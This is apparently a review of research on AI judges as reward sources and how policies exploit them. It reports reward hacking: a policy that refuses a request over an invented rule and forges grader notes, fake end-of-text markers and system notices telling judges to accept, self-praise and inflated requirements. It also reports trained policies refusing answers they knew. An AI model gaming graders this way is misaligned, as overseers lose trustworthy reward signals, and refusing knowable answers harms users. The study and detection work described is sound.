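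Checking an answer is easier than producing one when the answer shows the evidence for it, as a completed crossword does, or a proof that spells out each step. When the answer to an accounting question is a bare number, the only way to check it is to do the calculation again. Newer models can solve far more of these questions than GPT-4o could. But developers choose training problems that the policy sometimes gets wrong, and a judge of similar ability that has no reference answer will get many of the same ones wrong.

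### Near-empty answers

A judge can accept a response that contains no answer, even when it has the correct answer to compare against. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed and the policy began to write little more than "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting. They then tested ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the string, and asked whether the string matched the answer.

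On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these empty answers, and Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, accepted 66.8%. GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%, but their worst cases were much higher. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 53.6% of one set of school arithmetic problems, and Claude accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of a set of harder mathematics problems. All of these judges had scored above 92% on VerifyBench, which uses answers from models that were really attempting the problems.

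One likely explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself, finds that its result matches the reference, and accepts the answer without checking it closely. Yu and colleagues withheld images from their grading model to guard against this. Hiding the question cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on the school arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. But on a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be other causes too. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models had the best mix of accuracy and resistance to such errors, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter ones wrongly accepted answers more often.

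The fault was easy to fix with training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers had already reduced its average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples containing only the first sentence of a solution, all labelled as wrong, the rate fell to 0.1%. None of the ten test strings appeared in the added examples, and the new judge still agreed closely with people, with a kappa of 0.90. These tests cover only empty answers, though, so they don't show whether the judge would catch a convincing mistake in the middle of a long answer.

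### Self-preference and preference leakage

Judges often score their own answers above those of other models. A strong model's answers may be better, so this preference isn't necessarily bias. Suppose a judge prefers its own answer in 70% of comparisons. If experts prefer the judge's answer in 65% of the same comparisons, only the remaining five percentage points need another explanation. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues make this kind of correction, using gold judgements as a proxy for each answer's quality.

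A judge can also seem to favour its own answers because it doesn't know the correct one. If it wrongly believes the telephone expense is \$3,000, it will accept that figure from any model, but it makes this mistake more often than other models do, so its leniency shows up mostly on its own answers. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference or only their own. An expert's reference narrowed the gap, as one would expect if part of it came from not knowing the answer.

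Some tests find no favouritism. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude models labelled messages written by AI agents, and a panel of other judges checked the labels. The panel found that the Claude judges were too lenient on 1 of 52 messages from Claude models and 6 of 128 from other models. With so few messages, the test could reliably detect a bias only if the judges were too lenient on about 19% or more of Claude's messages.

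A judge may also favour models trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model to imitate each set of answers. The three larger models then judged the copies against each other. Two judges compare the same answers, so any difference between their verdicts comes from the judges. The leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own copy exceeds the two judges' average for that copy. If two copies are evenly matched and each judge prefers its own 60% of the time, the score is 20%.

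For GPT-4o and Gemini, with copies of Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6%. It depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

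The score between GPT-4o and Llama was about zero (−0.1% with Mistral-7B and 1.7% with a Qwen model). This doesn't prove that the two judges are impartial, because the score only detects differences between them. If both like the same style, each will favour the other's copy as much as its own.

The judges didn't seem to recognise their copies. When asked to identify them, they did about as well as guessing, although a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three copies apart 82.4% of the time. The judges responded partly to style. In a repeat of the experiment with a newer Gemini judge, the GPT–Gemini score was 17.5%. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style lowered it to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The bias was also much weaker (5.2%) when the small models learned from the larger models' preferences between answers instead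 of imitating their answers. Learning from preferences is closer to how RLAIF works.

Li and colleagues then used human labels to test possible remedies. GPT-4 compared answers from models trained on its output with answers from other models, and its errors favoured the related models by 17.8 percentage points. Telling it about the problem didn't help (18.3), and having it reason before the verdict helped a little (15.6). Correcting its scores afterwards with a separate set of labelled examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

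### Judging research proposals

Some of the hardest things to judge have no reference answer, and even experts often disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, Anthropic, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs with labels in which researchers reported strong confidence. An experienced researcher would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

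Fable 5 chose correctly in about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%), while guessing would get 46 right on average. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance, and it was probably worse than the researchers.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the model had tried hard enough. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including reading and discussion, while the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores. Also, the labels record which proposal researchers preferred, but the other one might have led to a better result.

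The wording of the judge's prompt can greatly affect its verdicts in such tasks. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on whether research proposals were sound with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the weak ones. A harsher prompt raised that to 55.6%, but also led the model to reject about a quarter of the sound ones.

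### Human bias, reasoning and debiasing

Human judges are imperfect too. Krumdick and colleagues' annotators had the correct solutions, yet all three gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of answers. Style may also sway people, since surface form alone predicted two thirds of MT-Bench's human votes, though tidier answers may also tend to be better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that a judge trained on human labels inherits their biases and inconsistencies. So part of an AI judge's apparent bias may come from the people who labeled its training data.

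Reasoning before the verdict seems to help with some biases. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, three judges with strong reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, lost 10% to 12% of their correct verdicts across the 12 tests, compared with 27% for Qwen2.5-7B. But Kimi K2, which they don't count among the reasoning models, also lost 12%, so the difference may be due as much to the judges' general ability as to reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason five times about near-empty answers and took the majority verdict. This lowered the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted these answers from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

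Training against specific biases works better. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on pairs in which the worse answer was often longer, more confident or better formatted. The share of correct verdicts the model lost to these biases fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the altered pairs lowered it only to 20.7%, though that model scored slightly higher on all four general benchmarks.

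The new judge may have overcorrected for style. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones, whereas a judge that ignored style should do about equally well on both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse on the altered pairs. In the new judge's training data, an unusually confident or polished answer was usually the wrong one, so the judge may have learned to mark such answers down. If so, a policy would lose reward for giving a correct answer with justified confidence.

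## What happens when a model is optimised against an AI judge?

A policy trained against an AI judge almost always learns to score higher with that judge. At first its answers often improve too. Later they may stop improving or get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. This is easiest to study when the judge is a separate model that stays frozen during training, because then only the policy changes.

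### How true quality peaks and falls

Developers had often noticed the effect, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to grade every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. During optimisation, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose, peaked and then fell.

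Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance between the trained policy and its starting point. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how soon the decline sets in. The peak comes at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the whole gain has gone by $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. So whatever the constants, a policy that moves 2.7 times as far as the peak (7.4 times in KL distance) is no better than when it started, and any further training makes it worse than that.

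Larger reward models led to higher peak gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL distance, so the penalty achieved no more than stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their settings.

Simple random errors can't produce such a fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, because luck accounts for half of its lead. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves average quality, but by half as much as the scores suggest. A decline requires another kind of error, such as a fault in the judge that the policy can learn to trigger.

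How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare optimisation to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. A reward model trained on $M$ comparisons has information about at most $2M$ answers, so it can't reliably find a winner among more than that. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

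$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between answers, $K$ the KL distance and $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

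A law of this form closely fitted the experiments by Aouad and colleagues ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%), which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. But they selected or reweighted a policy's answers instead of running reinforcement learning. The law also covers only reward models that learn from comparisons, so it gives no limit for a language model that judges from a prompt alone.

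### Reasoning judges and an invented rule

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with language models as judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned, which they had learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges.

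The policies hacked every judge that scored without reasoning. Most eventually earned the full 9 points from their training judge while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and usually let the gold score peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't either at any of four strengths.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers of a policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning judge, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked, even though its gold score had risen. Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters had seemed to solve the problem because the policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

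In one case, the user asks for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refuses, claiming that the platform's rules forbid it to write text of any kind, and offers help with other topics. It then prints a line announcing the end of the response, but keeps writing in the style of a grader's notes. In these notes it praises the refusal, invents a rule against essays, personal development plans and 350-word texts, and repeats many times that the request breaks this rule. The gold judge accepts the invented rule as real, calls the refusal correct and gives it a score of 9.

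The policy used this strategy consistently in the roughly 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to describe the strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a different judge in a public benchmark. In Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline model's, and the baseline scores 50% by definition. The table includes a second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs.

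| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

The policy trained with pairwise comparisons learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, which counted against the competing answer. The policy also inserted false end-of-text markers and praised its own work. The two Qwen policies trained against the scoring judges did not find such effective tricks and did less well on the benchmark.

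Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have been crucial, because when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges through reinforcement learning alone, the policies' gold scores collapsed again. A likely explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge also picks up its blind spots, so a trick that works on one works on the other. If so, the policy was overoptimised all along, but this couldn't be seen in the gold score. The same could happen in any experiment that uses an AI model's verdicts as the truth.

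Testing the judges in advance would not have revealed the difference either. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used the gold judge's rubrics but didn't reason scored 89.7, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet gold scores fell for the policies trained with the first judge but not for those trained with the second. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in rewards, cites a related case where a judge using checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

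### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Experimenters can check answers to mathematics problems without relying on another AI model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, against eight frozen judges in 12 combinations. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. It judged whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

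Some of the results, averaged over repeated runs, appear below. Accuracy is the share of 200 held-out problems that the policy solved when it always chose its most likely next word. In the control runs, the reward came from the true answers instead of a judge.

| Source of reward | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepted, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
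| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| True answers (control) | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | |
| True answers (control) | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | |

The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded this. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points at any checkpoint in any of the 12 pairs. Gao and colleagues found an initial improvement that was later lost, whereas Wang found no clear initial improvement.

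The control runs, which used the true answers for grading, help to show how much of this was due to the judges. In a larger test on 500 problems, the control training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the same training could have improved that policy with correct grading. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of progress under the better judges may be due to the short training run. The short run does not explain its drops to 9% and 2%, because nothing similar happened in the control.

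A developer watching only the training rollouts could have missed all this. The rollouts' accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang examined four of those 11 pairs more closely and found that the policy's random samples had mostly become more like the answers to which it already gave the highest probability, and those answers had hardly improved.

The wrong answers that judges accepted looked ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave this solution 0.82 out of 1.

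According to the model by Rad and colleagues, training should have reduced the number of wrong answers if the judges' errors had been random, because every pair started with a true-positive rate above its false-positive rate. With each judge's cut-off set to accept 80% of right answers, the initial false-positive rates were between 16% and 56%. But by steps 101 to 150 they had reached about 50% for the Qwen 7B judge and 76% to 99% for the others, as the policies moved towards the kinds of wrong answer that the judges accepted.

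### The judge's skill or the skill gap?

Wang wanted to know what determines how fast this happens. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's work supports the view that it depends on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. If so, every new generation of policies needs a stronger judge. Alternatively, the speed may depend only on the judge's own skill.

To separate the two, Wang compared a 3-billion-parameter judge grading the smaller policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge grading the larger one. The policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner, depending on the threshold, even though that judge had the larger advantage over its policy in both size and measured skill. If the gap were what mattered, that judge should have taken at least as long to fool. A second comparison supported the same conclusion.

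The results across all 12 pairs are less clear. Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Policies fooled judges with a higher AUC less thoroughly (a rank correlation of −0.69). How thoroughly they fooled a judge correlated more weakly with the skill gap (−0.30), but the confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. With only two policies, the skill gap varies almost entirely with the judge's skill, so the experiment has little power to separate the two.

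It also barely tests the most concerning case, where the policy is clearly stronger than the judge. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved nearly as many problems (58.5% against 61%). It also came from a different model family, and family made a large difference elsewhere. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the false-positive rate rose 37% of the way from its starting value to 100% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

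### Predicting the first loophole

The near-empty answers that Zhao and colleagues collected show that a judge can have many faults at once. A fault has no effect on training until the policy produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine two quantities that a developer can measure before training:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

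Here $N$ is the number of rollouts in a training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the policy's answers that show a particular pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is the expected number of rewards per step for answers with that pattern at the start of training.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 known patterns, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a fake system notice that tells the judge to accept. In one run, the policy made empty claims of correctness in 1.40% of its answers before training, and wrote fake system notices in 1.87%. The judge accepted the first pattern on 90% of problems and the second on 30%. With 256 rollouts per step, the exposures were

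$$256 \times 0.0140 \times 0.90 \approx 3.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.0187 \times 0.30 \approx 1.4.$$

The policy produced fake notices more often, but empty claims were expected to earn more than twice as many rewards. Exposure therefore predicted that the policy would exploit empty claims first. A formula fitted to earlier runs predicted that exploitation would start at about step 84, with a 90% range from 45 to 158. Exploitation started at step 60, with empty claims.

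The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, all of which could see the correct answer. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and was the one the policy produced most often in only two. In six further runs, including the worked example, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and exposure gave the correct prediction in all six.

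Lyu and colleagues seeded the patterns into the policies' fine-tuning data beforehand because the 1.5-billion-parameter policy rarely produced them on its own. Without seeding, it produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted all 19. The lowest exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited in the main runs was 1.92. Seeded examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six later ones. Three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment shows which loophole a policy finds first once it sometimes produces several, but not how often policies begin producing them naturally.

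All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Judges accept fewer of the model's other answers on these problems, so a trick that fools the judge earns about 2.6 times the advantage under GRPO that it would on easy ones.

A highly accurate judge can still be exploited. One judge, fine-tuned to check answers, graded 97.9% of the policy's own answers correctly, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from graded 93.3% correctly, and policies exploited it in only one of three runs. The accuracy test didn't include answers like "{", which the fine-tuned judge accepted on 63% of problems and the original model on 13%.

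Lyu and colleagues added a rule to reject the first pattern a policy had exploited, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy began using another pattern. Policies also switched patterns without any intervention. In one run, the policy first settled on "{", but by the end it had switched to "Thought process:", which the judge accepted more often.

Some newer judges rarely accept these strings. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the others. But researchers can calculate exposure only for patterns they have thought of and can detect. The solution about Randy's pictures, for example, matches none of the 14 patterns.

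### Misapplied criteria and missing criteria

A policy can earn undeserved reward from a rubric in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the criteria may leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

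Mahmoud and colleagues looked for misapplied criteria among those the judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

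The result was overoptimisation much like that found in 2022. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was still improving at the end of training.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to give both the dose of a drug and the maximum length of treatment. The judge might give credit when the answer gives only the dose (36% of the mistakes were of this kind), merely implies the length of treatment (35%), or discusses dosing in general without giving the required facts (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Some criteria are hard for any judge. In *Checking the Checkers*,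 18 judges had balanced accuracies of 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, where guessing would give 50%.

A better judge can't make up for what a rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions with the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

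The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or on the judge checking whether a statement was true. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including things (from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the others (from 51.6% to 49.6%). Its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

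HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76% of its weight on things an answer should contain. A policy can therefore raise its score partly by saying more, so a higher score is weaker evidence of better answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask people to compare the answers as a whole, so the preference for the untrained model comes only from AI judges, which may have penalised long answers too heavily. They also didn't test whether adding criteria for faults would fix the problem. Experts preferred the trained models in the studies by Goel and colleagues and by Liévin and colleagues, so training with rubrics doesn't always make answers worse.

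### Planting a bias and finding it in the logs

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins or which of the judge's biases caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second checked it for a particular habit, such as self-praise. The reward was

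$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer shows the habit and 0 otherwise. Because they recorded both parts, they could date the start of hacking to the point where the two scores had separated and the habit had become common among high-scoring answers.

Wang and colleagues planted biases towards four habits, one at a time, in training on instruction following and on health questions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It never exploited the bias towards blessing phrases in instruction following or the one towards a fixed format in health questions. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these habits too rarely to discover that they were rewarded. This fits the idea of exposure, since a bias has little effect if the policy seldom triggers it.

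The table shows the six runs in which hacking occurred. The odds ratio compares how common the habit was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio of 0.53 for self-praise means that the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half those in a poor one.

| Task | Habit rewarded | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
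| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

Within each task, hacking began sooner when the habit was more strongly associated with good answers. Such a habit spreads as the policy improves, while one associated with poor answers spreads only if it brings enough extra reward to outweigh that disadvantage. Once hacking had begun, most habits spread quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was difficult for the policy to produce. When asked for it directly, the policy succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other habits.

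Hacking also damaged useful skills. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with a bias towards self-praise lowered it to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, which an AI judge grades, the self-praising policy's score rose from 10.3 to 10.5.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs to detect hacking. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score, the bonus or the name of the planted habit. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a habit that might explain the rising scores, and counts how often it appears. It then narrows down the step at which the habit began to spread rapidly and checks high-scoring answers from around that point.

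The agent found hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking started were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it placed the start of the format hack 82 steps too late. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three runs. One likely reason is that a polished answer doesn't look suspicious until the monitor can see that the policy has begun to write all its answers that way. Every run contained a single planted bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would handle several biases at once.

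Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no other judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities closes as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the measure levelled off or reversed partway through training, while the judge's own scores did not show when to stop. But the measure compares the policy only with the rubric's criteria, so it can't detect faults the rubric doesn't cover.

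## What does a model learn from its judge beyond the graded answers?

Most questions people ask a finished model are ones its judge never graded, so the damage from the judge's errors depends on what the policy carries over to new prompts. In the most detailed experiments, policies learned almost nothing general about which individual answers were right, but they learned a lot about which kinds of question to avoid and what an answer should look like. Policies can also pick up a judge's preferences from its scores alone, though the effects found so far are small. Long training can also make a model act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

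### What stays with the training questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering raised the expected reward only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each of the 814 runs used GRPO on 750 training questions and tested the policy on about as many new ones. The graders included an answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five open models about the size of the policies. The five open models were given no reference answer and returned a probability that the policy's answer was correct.

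With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut-offs. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers. Such strictness has a cost, however much the judge knows. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share $A$, it must reject at least

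$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones. Llama was right 83% of the time on one set of questions, so a judge that accepts 35% of its answers has to reject at least 58% of the right ones.

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question and hardly used it elsewhere. Judges accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on their grades more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

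The policies also picked up little of the knowledge behind correct verdicts. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with a rule that needs no training. Under this rule, the untrained model answers each question 32 times and abstains on the questions where its answers agree least, with the same overall abstention rate as the trained policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule, those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those whose judge saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above it. The last two differences could be due to chance. From a question-by-question comparison, Yue and Vance estimate that the grader's knowledge corrects about one new answer in a hundred.

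They explain this by noting that a reward selects among answers the policy already gives, and that no grader is there to select on a new question. The policy must then rely on its own confidence, which training teaches it to use. This still saves computation, because a single answer now replaces sampling 32 answers and counting them.

The form of an answer is different because a policy can use it on any question. A grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. With an OLMo judge, Llama began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, about twice as long as before, and it got right about a third of the questions it used to get wrong. So a policy can benefit from a judge's preference for a certain form. The distinction may also help explain how a single phrase such as "Thought process:" could spread through a training run, because the phrase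 fits every problem.

Yue and Vance put these effects on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary code | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges tended to reject | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers that all the judges tended to accept | 26% |
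| Rejected right answers, as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
| Accepted wrong answers if they were long | 67% |
| Rejected right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

### Twelve answers about former states

The last row of the table matters most for AI judges, because they tend to be less confident on certain subjects. In one set of 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those 12. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right, because at this setting it accepted only answers that it rated above 98%.

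Yue and Vance then asked the trained policy for the capitals of 270 other former states. Before training, Llama knew 187 of these capitals. Afterwards it said "I don't know" to 98% of them, including those of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary. It still answered for Kazakhstan and the United States, and refused to answer for only 1% of the present-day capitals it had known. When they blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer for.

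The other judges had similar effects. With four judges from different developers at the strictest setting, Llama lost 89–98% of the former-state capitals it knew and Qwen lost 53–82%. Strictness alone explains part of this loss. When Yue and Vance graded with an answer key and added random rejections until the policies abstained as often as those trained with the judges, Llama still lost 50% of these capitals and Qwen 19%.

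To test whether the twelve answers were responsible, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from a Mistral judge. They made versions of the list that differed only in the verdicts on the twelve answers, and trained two policies of each kind with each version.

| Former-state training answers rejected | Llama: known capitals refused | Qwen: known capitals refused |
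|---|---|---|
| None of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

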